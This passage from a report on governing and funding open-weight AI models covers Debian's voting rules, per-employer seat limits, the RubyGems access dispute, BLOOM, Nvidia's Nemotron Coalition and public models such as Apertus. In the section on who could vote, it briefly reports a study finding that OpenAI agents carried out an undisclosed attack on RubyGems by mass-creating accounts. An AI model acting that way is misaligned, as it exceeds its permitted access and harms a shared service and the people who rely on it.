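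The leading open-weight models also remain outside foundations. Neither the PyTorch Foundation nor the Agentic AI Foundation lists a model among its projects, and the Open Model Initiative still listed no complete model in June 2026. Money is a large part of the reason. The 12 Platinum and 6 Gold members on the hypothetical PyTorch board would together pay $5.1 million a year, less than half the estimated $12 million of processor time used to pre-train Apertus 70B.

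## Constitutions and elections in volunteer projects

At the foundations that hold PyTorch and MCP, companies pay for board seats. In some older software projects, contributors elect their leaders, and a written constitution limits what those leaders can do. Debian, a free operating system that volunteers have developed since 1993, has one of the most detailed constitutions. Python, a programming language, and Kubernetes, a system for running software across many servers, also limit how many of their elected leaders may work for the same company.

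Debian had no constitution for its first five years. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community* (2007), the management scholars Siobhán O'Mahony and Fabrizio Ferraro traced how its developers came to write one. The developers agreed that somebody needed formal authority, but they limited it with votes. They first valued leaders mainly for technical skill, and later gave more weight to building the organisation. A study of one successful project can't show that elections made it succeed. Still, the developers reached a shared understanding of their rules through years of argument, and a new project wouldn't gain that understanding by copying the constitution.

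### Who can overrule whom in Debian

Debian's voters are individuals, as at Apache. Each developer decides how to do their own work. Every year the developers elect a project leader, who appoints delegates to run particular areas, such as admitting new members. A technical committee of up to eight developers settles technical disputes, and a secretary runs the votes and interprets the constitution. The table follows the current constitution, which Debian ratified in March 2022 (Debian, 2022).

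| Decision | Who can overrule or change it | Majority needed |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's technical choice about their own work | Technical committee | 3:1 within the committee |
| A decision by the leader or a delegate | All developers | Simple majority |
| A decision by the technical committee | All developers | 2:1 |
| The constitution, the Social Contract or the Free Software Guidelines | All developers | 3:1 |

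The leader can replace a delegate at any time but can't reverse a decision the delegate has made. Only delegates can admit or expel developers. A leader who wanted to expel a critic would therefore have to find delegates willing to do it, and the other developers could vote to reverse the expulsion.

Developers can also act quickly. A developer needs five sponsors to put a resolution to a vote. With ten sponsors, a resolution against a decision by the leader or a delegate can suspend that decision at once. Developers then vote immediately on whether to keep it suspended until the full vote.

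Outside organisations hold Debian's money and other property, but the constitution gives them no authority over the project's decisions. It also gives nobody the power to make a volunteer work. Developers can vote for a feature, but Debian won't get it unless someone is willing to write it.

### A quorum and a supermajority

Debian calculates its quorum from the square root of the number of developers, N:

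Q = √N ÷ 2, and the quorum is 3Q.

For 1,000 developers, √1,000 is about 31.6, so Q is 15.8 and the quorum is 47.4. At least 48 developers must rank a proposal above the default option, "None of the above". The quorum applies to these votes rather than to total turnout, so a proposal that only 40 developers preferred to the default would fail even if 500 people voted. Because the quorum grows with the square root of the number of developers, a project with 4,000 developers would need only 95 such votes.

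Suppose 300 of the 1,000 developers prefer a constitutional amendment to the default and 110 prefer the default. The amendment easily meets the quorum, but it needs a 3:1 majority, which is at least 3 × 110 = 330 votes, so it fails by 30. About 73% of the developers with a preference support it, short of the required 75%. The same 300 votes would be enough to overrule the technical committee, which requires a 2:1 majority, or 2 × 110 = 220 votes.

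A company that wanted to rewrite the constitution would need three-quarters of the votes, which would be very hard to get among volunteers with many different employers. Blocking a change is much easier. A group with slightly more than a quarter of the votes could prevent developers from closing a loophole it benefited from.

### How the ranked ballot works

In August 2026 Debian's 1,045 developers voted on whether contributors could use large language models in their work for the project. The ballot had eight proposals and "None of the above". Voters could rank as many options as they liked, including several equally.

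Debian's secretary first drops any proposal that misses the quorum or fails to get its required majority against the default option. One proposal would have banned AI-assisted contributions by amending the Social Contract, so it needed a 3:1 majority. It lost to the default by 144 votes to 257, according to Debian's *General Resolution* (2026). Another proposal, to reject the technology "as far as practical", lost by 176 to 230.

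The remaining six proposals were then compared in pairs, and "Responsible Use of Generative AI" won by beating each of the other five. It neither endorses nor bans the tools, holds contributors responsible for what they submit, and encourages but does not require them to disclose AI assistance. It beat a proposal with stricter conditions by 203 to 148, and one that disallowed AI output in direct contributions by 251 to 139.

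All six options beat the default, and the proposal to disallow AI output did so by 213 to 192. If the leader had been able to put that proposal alone to a yes-or-no vote, it might well have passed, and so might one that allowed AI. The leader could then have decided the result by choosing the question. Debian's rules reduce that power because any developer who finds five sponsors can add an option to the ballot.

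Pairwise votes don't always produce a clear winner. Suppose 45 voters rank three proposals in the order A, B, C, another 30 prefer B, C, A, and 25 prefer C, A, B. A beats B by 70 to 30, B beats C by 75 to 25, and C beats A by 55 to 45. Debian breaks such a cycle by dropping the weakest victory, the one with the fewest votes on the winning side. In this example, the weakest victory is C's over A, with 55 votes. Without that victory, nothing beats A, so A wins.

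At least 409 developers, about 39% of those eligible, took part in the 2026 vote. That is respectable turnout for a volunteer project, although most members didn't vote even after weeks of debate on the subject.

### Debian's votes on systemd and AI models

The hardest test of these rules was a dispute over systemd, a program that starts and manages the other software on a Linux computer. Supporters wanted a modern standard, but opponents objected that systemd took over too many jobs and that other programs were coming to depend on it. In February 2014 the technical committee split four to four between systemd and a rival called Upstart, and the chair used his casting vote to make systemd the default.

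The whole membership then took up the argument. One developer proposed barring packages from requiring a particular start-up program. In November 2014 the developers voted that no general resolution was needed, which left the matter to ordinary technical decisions. Several members of the committee resigned around this time. Critics of systemd started a fork called Devuan, which is still active. When developers voted again in December 2019, they backed systemd while supporting work on alternatives.

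The constitution gave Debian a decision that everyone could check, and the project kept releasing new versions. But the decision didn't persuade the losing side, and the project lost experienced people. Within two months of the 2014 vote, the developers responded to the dispute by limiting how long anyone could stay on the technical committee, whose members had previously served indefinitely.

In 2025 Debian came close to voting on which AI models count as free software, a question that directly affects open-weight models. On 21 April Mo Zhou, a Debian developer, proposed that a model released without its original training data or training program should not count, even under a free licence. The rule would have been stricter than the Open Source Initiative's definition, which accepts a detailed description of the data instead of the data itself. Eight developers sponsored the proposal, according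 to Debian's *General Resolution* (2025).

Zhou withdrew the proposal in early May, explaining in Debian's *withdrawing Proposal A* (2025) that the community was "underprepared to vote on this". Sam Hartman also withdrew the alternative he had drafted, to reduce the chance of an accidental vote. Other developers could have taken over Zhou's proposal, but no vote was held.

Waiting was probably sensible, since a rushed vote would have bound the project to an answer that many members didn't yet understand. But without a vote, the delegates who check new packages have to decide whether a given model may go into Debian. An electorate for open-weight models would regularly face technical questions like this one, and its members would have less in common than Debian's do.

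### Limits on seats per employer

Two of the eight Debian committee members who voted on systemd worked for Canonical, the company that developed its competitor, Upstart. There is no sign that they voted against their own judgment, but some developers complained about the conflict of interest. Debian's constitution does not limit how many committee members can share an employer.

Python adopted its current governance system after its creator, Guido van Rossum, stepped down as leader in 2018. The core team, a group of trusted contributors, elects a five-person steering council after each major release. From the start, *PEP 13* (2018) has allowed no more than two council members to work for the same employer. If three of the top five candidates share an employer, the lowest-placed of the three loses the seat and the sixth-placed candidate moves up.

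Kubernetes lets no company hold more than a third of the seats on its steering committee, which means at most two of the seven. The technical committee of Nephio, a project for automating telecoms networks, can have up to 20 members, but only one from any company or group of related companies.

| | Python | Kubernetes | Nephio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | 5 | 7 | Up to 20 |
| Most seats for one employer | 2 | 2 | 1 |
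| Who votes | Core team members, whom existing members admit by a two-thirds vote | Members of the project with at least 50 contributions in the past year, plus approved exceptions | Active contributors |
| If a job change breaks the limit | One or more of those affected must resign | Enough of them must resign, or all of that company's members lose their seats | Only one person per company at any time |

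Companies often hire the leaders of projects they depend on, so projects need rules for when a job change gives one company too many seats on the governing council. Python requires a resignation but doesn't specify whose. A participant in the discussion *Flaw in PEP 8015 vote for Steering Committee* explained that the drafters had left this to the council members involved. In Kubernetes, if nobody volunteers to resign, the company loses all its seats and the project holds a special election, so the company's staff have good reason to agree on who will leave.

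Kubernetes also applies its limit after an acquisition. Suppose two of the seven members of such a committee worked for Nvidia and two for Hugging Face. If Nvidia bought Hugging Face, all four would work for Nvidia or a company it owned, and two would have to resign once the purchase was complete. Under the Kubernetes rules, if Nvidia argued that Hugging Face was still independent, the committee members who worked for neither company would decide.

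These limits prevent one company's employees from outvoting everyone else on the council, but employees of two companies could still do so together. In Kubernetes, two employees from each of two companies would hold four of the seven votes, enough to pass most decisions.

The limits apply to how many seats a company's employees can hold, not to how many voters it can employ. Both Python and Kubernetes fill several seats at once by methods that let a united majority win all of them. If one company employed 60% of Python's core team and they voted together, they could choose the whole council, as long as no more than two of the winners worked for the same company. In 2025, four of the seven seats on Kubernetes' steering committee were open (Kubernetes, *Announcing the 2025 Steering Committee Election Results*, 2025), so a similar bloc could have chosen a majority of the committee in a single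 election.

Kubernetes has rules that make it harder for a company to organise its employees into a voting bloc. Candidates need endorsements from voters at three different employers. They can't campaign under their company's brand, and their employers can't solicit votes for them. Proving that a manager had quietly told a team how to vote would be difficult, though a secret ballot would at least keep the manager from checking how they voted.

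### RubyGems: who held the accounts

RubyGems.org hosts software packages for the Ruby programming language, much as Hugging Face hosts models. For years, volunteers and part-time contractors maintained the site and the two programs that download and install its packages, RubyGems and Bundler. Ruby Central, a non-profit, paid for the hosting and some of the work. In September 2025, the maintainers and Ruby Central found they disagreed about who was in charge.

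The projects had short written policies on contributors, but no constitution. Brockmeier (2025), in *The RubyGems.org takeover*, found no indication that the maintainers had ever agreed to give Ruby Central authority over the two programs. In practice, control depended on who had administrator access on GitHub at a level above the projects. Five people had that access, and Marty Haught, Ruby Central's director of open source, wasn't one of them. Ruby Central was legally responsible for the service, but couldn't remove anyone's access without asking one of those five to do it.

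On 10 September, at Haught's request, an administrator named Hiroshi Shibata gave him top-level access and took it away from three others, including André Arko and Samuel Giddins, who had both left roles at Ruby Central. Four days later a maintainer, Martin Emde, proposed written rules that would require a vote to remove someone. Shibata restored everyone's access on the 16th. On the 18th Haught called Emde's draft "a great start", and the same day Ruby Central's board decided to remove Arko's and Giddins's access to the service and their right to change the code. Haught then removed four people from the GitHub account.

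Ruby Central's *RubyGems Fracture Incident Report* (2026) calls the complete removals a mistake. According to the report, Ruby Central meant to reduce the two departing engineers' access only temporarily, and Haught didn't know that the setting he changed would remove access completely. Ruby Central had no written procedure for removing staff when they left. The maintainers had heard similar explanations the week before, and several no longer believed them. Within a week, all six people who called themselves "the maintainers" had lost their access, resigned or refused to return.

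Ruby Central had a reasonable case for wanting some control. It ran a service that millions of developers relied on, and people no longer on its payroll could still administer that service. It also objected to Arko's proposal to provide on-call support in return for the site's download logs, which contained personal data. Arko replied that he had wanted only company-level information. But permission to run the service was not separated from permission to change the code, so when Ruby Central secured the service, it also took control of the code.

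Money made the dispute worse. Haught had said in June that Ruby Central hadn't raised enough to cover its $1.4 million budget for 2025. Sidekiq, a company that makes software for Ruby, then withdrew a $250,000 sponsorship over a conference speaker. Arko said he had been told that sponsors' funding depended on his removal. One board member wrote that the board had faced a deadline to tighten its controls or lose funding. Ruby Central denied that any sponsor had set such a condition, and a former employee of Shopify, the sponsor most people suspected, also doubted it. It is still unclear whether any sponsor did. A non-profit with more secure funding would have found it easier to wait for Emde's rules.

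On 17 October 2025 Ruby's creator, Yukihiro Matsumoto, announced that the language's core team would take over RubyGems and Bundler to provide "long-term stability and continuity", as quoted in LWN's *Transition of RubyGems Repository Ownership*. Ruby Central kept RubyGems.org. The former maintainers could copy the code, and they started their own server, gem.coop. In October it could pass on packages from RubyGems.org but couldn't accept new ones, so it still depended on a site they no longer controlled.

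Ruby Central acknowledged that the independent security audit it commissioned was inconclusive because important logs no longer existed. *Ruby Central's Destructive Legacy* (Arko, 2026) reports that the legal dispute was still unresolved in July 2026. It adds that Ruby Central's directors still choose their own successors, and that two of the five worked for companies sponsoring the organization. Arko is a party to the dispute, but the two points about the board are easy to check.

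Emde's rules might have prevented the break if the projects had adopted them a year earlier, but only if the people with administrator access had obeyed them, because GitHub would have let any of them ignore the vote. The Kubernetes charter addresses this problem more directly by giving the elected committee control over access to the project's code repositories, websites and build systems, which Kubernetes lists individually. A project could add a technical safeguard by requiring two administrators with different employers to approve any removal.

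Transformers and llama.cpp have a similar weakness, because their contributors' customs about who reviews what wouldn't bind Nvidia once it owned Hugging Face.

### Who would vote on open-weight models?

Debian took years to decide who counted as a member, and an open-weight ecosystem would have to answer the same question before it held an election. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the work of Elinor Ostrom, an economist who studied how communities manage shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. Two of her principles are that a lasting community has clear boundaries, and that most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them. For open-weight models, these principles conflict. It's easy to list the companies that train large models, but they are a small part of the people affected. Nobody could list everyone affected, because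 that includes almost everyone to some degree.

The developers of base models would be the easiest electorate to verify. If a vote required a serious training run, each fake voter would cost millions of dollars, so fake voters would hardly be a problem. With perhaps a few dozen members, turnout would be high. But the electorate would again be a club of companies, with some shared interests against everyone else. For example, they might all prefer weak outside checks on their releases. Lowering the cost of entry would admit universities and small laboratories, but it would also let a large company qualify several times through firms it had funded.

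**Makers of derivative models** are a broader group, with a direct interest in licences, file formats and the treatment of their work on the hub. But a modest fine-tune costs only about $34 in processor time, so 1,000 accounts with one model each would cost $34,000, and compressed copies of a small model would cost far less. A company that stood to gain millions from a change in ranking rules could easily pay that.

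Counting activity instead of models doesn't solve this. Kubernetes' *2026 Steering Committee Election* (2026) sets the threshold at 50 contributions a year, including comments. That is about one a week, which a program could easily make. Kubernetes is safer than this suggests because voters must also be members of the project, and existing contributors have to vouch for them. Debian's delegates likewise examine each applicant. This vetting works, but it's slow. If checking one person took an hour, checking 200,000 makers of derivatives would take 100 people working full time for a year.

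Automated accounts would be a much bigger threat in an election among Hugging Face's 18 million users. *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* (Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx, 2026) found that AI agents created a large number of accounts on RubyGems in May 2026. Those accounts would have been just as useful for winning an election, though that wasn't the agents' aim.

Low turnout would make the problem worse. If 1% of 18 million members voted and rejected a proposal by 94,000 to 86,000, someone with 10,000 false accounts could reverse the result. Debian's quorum wouldn't help, because its formula would require only about 6,400 votes, which the false accounts could supply on their own. The formula suits a project that has met or examined most of its members. A site that gives an account to anyone with an email address would need a quorum set at a fixed percentage of members,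 and turnout might fall far short of it, as it did in Facebook's 2009 vote.

A smaller electorate of verified users would be more practical. Universities, hospitals and companies that run open models could register as organisations. Each would have one vote, and related companies would have to share one. This would leave out hobbyists, who could perhaps elect their own representative after proving their identity.

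Members of the public who never download a model can still be harmed by one, for instance if criminals use it for fraud. They have the strongest claim to a say on safety rules but little reason to follow disputes over file formats. A project could choose a panel at random from a national population register and pay its members for their time. Bots can't get onto such a register, and a panel of 100 doesn't depend on mass turnout. But the members would need weeks of briefing, and whoever chose the experts to brief them would have considerable influence over the outcome.

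Secret ballots would make vote-buying riskier in any of these groups. Since 2022 Debian has kept each developer's vote secret, so a buyer can't check a public list to see how someone voted. Developers can still confirm that their own vote was counted, which may also let them prove to a buyer how they voted.

No single electorate seems right for every decision. Ostrom's principles allow for layers of government, each with its own members, and the layers of this ecosystem have fairly natural constituencies. Contributors could elect the people who run a software library, much as Python's contributors do. Model makers and registered users could share a board that sets a hub's ranking rules, with no more than two seats going to people from the same employer. Members of the public could take part in safety decisions, where the other groups have the most to gain from being lenient.

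Such boards could control only what the project held. If a hub's board had authority over the servers, it could change how the site ranked models or refuse to list one, but it couldn't order a company to train anything. Debian can't make a volunteer write a program, and a training run costs far more than a volunteer's time. If Moonshot decided to keep its next Kimi model closed, a unanimous vote by everyone who had built on K3.1 Pro wouldn't get them the weights. They could vote to train a replacement, but they would need a way to pay for it.

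## How open model projects are organised and paid for

Projects that train open models have got their money, staff and processors from companies, charities, volunteers and public supercomputing centres. A supplier can usually stop a project by withdrawing, but it doesn't always decide what the project trains or publishes.

### Who decides and who pays in 14 projects

Linåker and colleagues interviewed 17 developers from 14 open language-model projects in North America, Europe, Africa and Asia, for 30 to 60 minutes each. They started with 250 popular models on Hugging Face and chose projects that people downloaded and discussed a lot. That search missed the volunteer projects they knew of, so they added several of those and some others. Eleven of the 17 interviewees came from the added projects.

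A sample chosen this way can't show how common each kind of project is, and most of the accounts come from a single insider. One of the four researchers also works at Hugging Face, which ran two of the projects. Still, the interviews show clearly who makes the decisions. The table has one example of each of the five forms the researchers identified.

| Form | Example | Who decides | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
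| One company | Llama | Meta | Meta |
| One research institute | SEA-LION, for Southeast Asian languages | AI Singapore, at the National University of Singapore | Mainly Singapore's government, with help from partners |
| Several institutes | OpenGPT-X, for the EU's 24 official languages | Ten German organisations, led by the research institute Fraunhofer IAIS | German taxpayers |
| Volunteers backed by a non-profit | Bielik, for Polish | The founders of the SpeakLeash Foundation | The foundation, with processors from the Cyfronet supercomputing centre |
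| Volunteers backed by a company | BLOOM | Working groups, with Hugging Face having the final say | Hugging Face for staff; the French state for processors |

Partners can have influence without a vote. AI Singapore relies on other organisations for data and expertise, and signs contracts with most of them. In OpenGPT-X, the grant agreement gave each partner a specific job. The Technical University of Dresden, for example, handled evaluation.

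SpeakLeash has about 100 active volunteers and another 3,500 people who mostly follow its discussions. The volunteers have built tools for collecting data and contributed more than 60,000 responses to surveys about toxic language. But the founders decide how to train Bielik, partly because few people in Poland know how.

It can be hard to classify a project as either non-profit or company-run. Cohere for AI, the non-profit arm of the startup Cohere, ran Aya, a project that covered 101 languages and had more than 3,000 contributors. Linåker and colleagues count Aya as a non-profit project in one place and a company project in another. The company label may be more useful to a contributor who wants to know whether Aya will have money next year.

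In all five forms, a small group controls the training run. Volunteers can write test questions independently, but a change that one of them makes to the training data halfway through affects the whole model. More people can take part after release, when they can fine-tune their own copies.

Many of the projects also build on a company's model to save money. Bielik uses Mistral's weights, Aya's first model used Google's, and later versions of SEA-LION use Meta's and Google's. These groups control their own derivatives, but they would have to find another base if those companies stopped publishing weights.

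None of the 14 projects belongs to a foundation like the one that holds PyTorch. Linåker and colleagues mention a language model outside this group, RWKV, that the LF AI & Data foundation hosts. A foundation can therefore hold a model, although RWKV is far smaller than the leading open-weight models.

### BLOOM and the BigScience workshop

The BigScience workshop is probably the most thorough attempt so far to share the running of a large model project. Hugging Face started it in 2021, and more than 1,000 people from over 250 organisations and 66 countries took part. In July 2022 they published BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters that can write in 46 human languages.

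The organisers first invited 200 to 300 people, then opened the project to anyone, which attracted about 1,000. One organiser spent a lot of time looking for people outside their own contacts, such as researchers interested in South America. People could contribute without technical skills, and many volunteers joined to learn from one another.

Participants in the BLOOM project divided into working groups on subjects such as data, modelling and how the project was organised. A volunteer could join a group and argue for a choice, but Hugging Face's chief science officer made the final decision. Most of the company's employees took part, and between 12 and 45 of them worked on BLOOM full time. Only Hugging Face dealt with the supercomputer's administrators.

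BLOOM was trained on Jean Zay, a public supercomputer near Paris. Training used 384 GPUs for about 117 days, or 1.08 million GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $2.2 million at $2 an hour. If each full-time employee cost $150,000 a year, Hugging Face's staff would have cost between $1.8 million and $6.75 million for a year's work. The company may well have spent more on BLOOM than the French state did.

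France could have stopped the project by refusing access to the processors, but Hugging Face had more control over the model. The company had the staff to follow every working group, and nobody else could arrange a training run. Its share of the work gave it authority that a volunteer with a few hours a week could hardly match.

A developer from EleutherAI, another volunteer project, doubted that the working groups were a good idea, telling Linåker and colleagues that "committees are very inefficient ways to reach consensus". The developer argued that when a decision has to guide dozens of people, they end up looking for a compromise rather than agreement. EleutherAI keeps central control of its main software tools, so this developer already preferred a different approach. BigScience did finish its model, but it had a company that could settle disputes.

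After BLOOM's release, contributors took the code and methods to other organisations, including Mistral and Cohere. Hugging Face used what it learned to improve its hub and software libraries. Participants also released BLOOMZ, a version that follows instructions better. But BigScience never trained a successor of similar size, and smaller models from Meta soon outperformed BLOOM in English.

BigScience was a temporary workshop and never registered as a legal organisation. It had no income of its own and no members obliged to pay for another model. When the workshop ended, its volunteers kept the weights, the code and their experience, but they had no processors to train the next one.

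If someone organised a second BigScience in the same way after Nvidia bought Hugging Face, Nvidia would own the company with the final say. The organisers could avoid this by giving the working groups an elected committee and putting the agreement with the supercomputing centre in that committee's name.

### Which parts of BLOOM were a commons?

Garrido-Merchán lists five layers of AI that a community could hold in common: data, computing power, models, knowledge and evaluation, and energy. He names BigScience, which built BLOOM, as an example in the models layer. The picture is more mixed when BLOOM is assessed on all five layers.

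| Layer | What participants shared | What they didn't control |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Working groups chose and documented the training texts | Most rights in the texts stayed with their owners |
| Computing power | The finished training run | France owned the supercomputer, and Hugging Face handled all contact with it |
| Model | Anyone could download and adapt the weights, within the licence | Hugging Face had the final say on the design |
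| Knowledge and evaluation | Code, methods and experience | Very little |
| Energy | An estimate of the carbon emissions | The electricity supply |

Garrido-Merchán uses "commons" to mean a resource that its users govern together, so free access alone doesn't make something a commons. Ostrom distinguished a pasture that anyone may graze without limit from one where a known group of farmers sets the rules, and only the second is a commons. BLOOM was partly a commons while the working groups were building it, but after release the weights were simply available to everyone.

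Model weights don't run out when more people use them, but hosting the files, documenting them and eventually training a better model takes scarce time and money. One of Ostrom's principles is that what people take from a commons should be in proportion to what they contribute. Garrido-Merchán warns that a commons is unstable if members can take without contributing. BigScience had no rule that would have prevented a company from building a product on BLOOM and contributing nothing to the next model.

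BLOOM also only partly met Ostrom's principle that people affected by rules can help change them. By the tests for capture, volunteers had a say in their groups' decisions but no binding vote, and they couldn't overrule Hugging Face. If they left, they could take the code but not their access to the supercomputer.

### Nathan Lambert's case for a consortium

Nathan Lambert, who co-wrote *The ATOM Report*, thinks companies will eventually fund open models together. In April 2026 he argued on Interconnects that a consortium is the only stable long-term way to pay for open models close to the frontier. The idea came to him after a conversation with Percy Liang, who leads Marin.

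He bases his argument on a prediction that competitive models will eventually cost billions of dollars. This assumes that the best models keep improving substantially. If progress slowed, an old open model would stay useful for longer, and there would be less need to share the cost of a new one.

Lambert then argues that a company able to pay that much will usually earn more by selling its best model than by giving it away, so most models that companies still publish will be smaller. He doubts that Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai can keep funding their current strategy. Alibaba's decision to keep Qwen4-Max closed fits this view, although other developers still publish very large models.

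Meanwhile, he expects more businesses to depend on open weights. A business that relies on an open model will want to be sure of getting the next version, especially if the developers of the best closed models no longer sell access to everyone. The many signatures on Microsoft's letter in support of open weights suggest wide interest, but signing costs nothing, so the signatures are poor evidence that the signatories would pay for a model.

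According to Lambert, many companies would pay a tenth of the cost of training a frontier model, or a fiftieth if the consortium worked well. For a model that cost $1 billion, those shares would be $100 million and $20 million. In return, members might influence decisions such as the model's size, or get early access so they could prepare software for it.

Even the smaller share, $20 million, is 57 times the PyTorch Foundation's top annual fee. Arcee AI spent about the same amount on its entire 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large (Dina, 2026, *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*). A company with $20 million could therefore fund a fiftieth of a frontier model or all of a weaker model that it would own outright. A consortium makes sense mainly for companies that need the stronger model.

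Lambert writes that his natural reaction is to expect such a project to fail, because training a good model requires focusing on a specific goal rather than trying to please every possible user. He still calls the consortium inevitable. That seems too strong, since companies that need a model may not agree on paying for one. They could also buy a closed model, keep using an older open one, or rely on a single rich sponsor.

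### Would competitors pay for the same model?

Readers who commented on the Interconnects article objected that the members would be competing on what they were supposed to share. One predicted that members would race to add private improvements, and that the shared model would become only "a minimum viable starting point". Another said that laboratories would keep their best training methods to themselves.

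Linåker and colleagues found some of this reluctance in existing projects. Some developers treated their training methods as trade secrets, and organisations were unwilling to share data they had spent a long time preparing. Most of the work between pre-training and release stayed inside each organisation. A consortium of model developers would need its members to share some of their most valuable knowledge.

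The objection is weaker for companies that use models but don't sell them. Two banks compete for customers, but neither loses much if the other has the same language model. Chipmakers' work on PyTorch grew after Meta gave up control of it, which also suggests that rivals will invest in something they all need. An interviewee from the National Library of Norway told Linåker and colleagues that competing organisations had worked together through the library because it couldn't favour any of them.

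Most banks can't train a large model themselves, so a consortium of users like them would have to hire a laboratory to do it. The companies paying for the model would then be separate from the one with the expertise to train it, and the contract could require the laboratory to publish the weights.

Users might still refuse to pay. Suppose 50 companies would each gain $30 million from a model that cost $1 billion. If they all joined, each would pay $20 million and be $10 million better off. But a company that stayed out could download the weights for free and keep the full $30 million. Its absence would raise each remaining company's share by only about $400,000, so it might reasonably expect the others to go ahead. If enough companies reasoned this way, the model would not get funded.

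Early access could make membership worth the money, but the head start might have to be long. Hugging Face found that interest in an open model lasts about six weeks on average. If members got the weights two months before everyone else, outsiders would often receive a model that people had already begun to replace, which would recreate some of the dependence the consortium was supposed to prevent.

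Members would also disagree about what to train. A phone maker might want a model with 3 billion weights, and a cloud company might want one with a trillion. The consortium could train several sizes, which would cost more, or let the largest contributors choose.

### Nvidia's Nemotron Coalition

The Nemotron Coalition looks a little like Lambert's consortium, but Nvidia provides most of what it needs. Nvidia (2026) launched it on 16 March with eight members: Black Forest Labs, Cursor, LangChain, Mistral, Perplexity, Reflection AI, Sarvam and Thinking Machines Lab. Their first project is a base model that Mistral and Nvidia are developing together.

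The other members can offer data, tests and expertise, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia launches Nemotron Coalition of AI labs to boost frontier models*. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, was expected to provide test data and specify what the model had to do well in practice. Nvidia trains the model on its own cloud service and plans to base its Nemotron 4 family on the model. When Nvidia announced the coalition, it gave members no vote on the model and set no minimum contribution.

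Nvidia announced Nemotron 4 on 1 December, with the first model due in early 2027 (Faisal, 2026, *Nvidia Unveils Nemotron 4, Its Next Open AI Models*). It already publishes models such as Nemotron 3.5 Lightning from its own Hugging Face account under the OpenMDW licence. Nvidia decides whether to release more models, though anyone can keep the weights it has already published.

Some members could manage without Nvidia more easily than others. Mistral already trains large models and could carry on with its own. LangChain makes software for AI agents, so it would probably have to switch to another company's model.

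Nvidia has a strong reason to keep funding its open Nemotron models. Bryan Catanzaro, one of three vice-presidents who lead more than 500 technical staff on Nemotron, said in Interconnects' *Why Nvidia builds open models with Bryan Catanzaro* that the project was a business decision and not charity. He explained that Nvidia has to know which calculations future AI models will rely on so that it can design chips for them. Its customers keep much of that information secret because it cost them a lot to discover.

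But Nvidia could learn most of this without publishing its models. Catanzaro's second reason for publishing them is that more people building AI means more demand for Nvidia's chips. Nvidia therefore seems more likely to keep funding training than to keep its promise to release the results.

Lambert suggests that Nvidia might cut back if Nemotron becomes good enough to annoy customers who sell their own models, if those customers build their own chips and reduce Nvidia's profits, or if Nvidia decides to keep its best model for itself. The coalition's members have no announced right to make Nvidia continue in any of these cases.

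### The US Energy Department's open models

The US Department of Energy is trying another arrangement for Genesis-Science-1, a model for scientific research. The model is part of the Genesis Mission, which President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up American science with AI. The department opened its Genesis Open Models Initiative in the summer of 2026, with Arcee as its first industry partner (Department of Energy, 2026).

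Arcee AI trains Genesis-Science-1, obtains the processors and handles the release, according to the company's *Announcing Genesis-Science-1, an Open-Weight Model for Scientific Research* (2026). Scientists at the national laboratories supply data, design realistic tasks and check the results. In the same announcement, the company said the model would have about a trillion parameters, build on its next Trinity models and come out by the end of 2026.

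Universities, companies and non-profits can apply to contribute data, tests or expertise. The department reviews each offer's scientific value, technical feasibility, rights to the material and available experts, then chooses the contributors. Contributors keep ownership of their material and set terms for its use. They get early access to test the model and a credit in the technical report, but no vote on the model's release.

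The Department of Energy wants a model that its laboratories can run on their own machines and keep unchanged for years. Open weights would allow this even if Arcee later closed its models or failed. According to the department's *About Genesis-Science-1*, the release will include the weights, a technical report and some of the tasks and demonstrations. The training data isn't listed, so another group might be unable to rebuild the model.

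Neither Arcee nor the department announced how much public money, if any, is going into the training run. Since Arcee has to find the processors, its investors may be taking much of the financial risk. The department can withdraw its scientists and data, but Arcee could still finish a more general model without them.

The department seems to have more influence over Reflection AI, which is also supplying it with open models. To do so, Reflection will use the government's own computing power, according to Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026). An agency that provides the processors can make publication a condition of using them. Reflection also belongs to the Nemotron Coalition, so it has some chance of continuing if either sponsor withdraws.

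Companies including Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also pay for part of the wider Genesis Mission. By October, they had committed $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to its consortium (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). Credits can be useful, but they usually tie the recipient to the donor's service.

Government funding also has critics. According to *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang, 2026), Darío Gil, who directs the Genesis Mission, has denied reports that his office was diverting research funds to the mission. Even if those reports are wrong, a public model has to compete with other science for money, and a new government may have different priorities.

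### Public models in Europe

European institutions have trained models with more direct public support. OpenGPT-X used 800,000 GPU-hours to train Teuken-7B, not counting experiments, which would cost $1.6 million at $2 an hour. An interviewee from Fraunhofer told Linåker and colleagues that it was good to give something back because taxpayers had paid for the work. The National Library of Norway similarly releases whatever the law allows.

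Switzerland's Apertus is the more ambitious example. The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre and trained it on Alps, a public supercomputer. Pre-training took about $12 million in processor time. Apertus is fully open, which is more open than Arcee plans to make Genesis-Science-1.

The table compares these projects with the two American ones. "Holds" means who publishes and licenses the weights, since copyright may not cover them.

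| Project | Who holds the weights | Who decides on release | Who can stop the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron Coalition | Nvidia for the Nemotron models; not announced for the base model it is making with Mistral | Nvidia for Nemotron | Nvidia |
| Genesis-Science-1 | Not announced, but presumably Arcee | Arcee, with the department reviewing its own material first | Arcee and its investors; the department can withdraw staff and data |
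| OpenGPT-X | The partners, under their agreement | The partners, led by Fraunhofer | The German government |
| Apertus | The Swiss institutions | The Swiss institutions | The Swiss government, which funds them |

In every row of the table, one company or government could cut off most of the funding. The European projects share decisions more widely, but a university that disagreed with its government's budget would have little chance of overturning it.

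A funder could reduce this risk by paying in stages and requiring the project to publish its weights, code and data after each one. Suppose a government cancelled a $12 million training run after paying for two-thirds of it. If the project had published everything up to that point, another group could finish the run for about $4 million in processor time instead of spending the whole $12 million to start again.

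## Reviewing models before release

Publishing the weights after each stage of training protects a project if its funder withdraws, but nobody can take back weights that turn out to be dangerous. In a release review, someone other than the developers checks a model before its weights are published. This is the last point at which anyone can keep a dangerous model from spreading.

### Why weights need an earlier check than software

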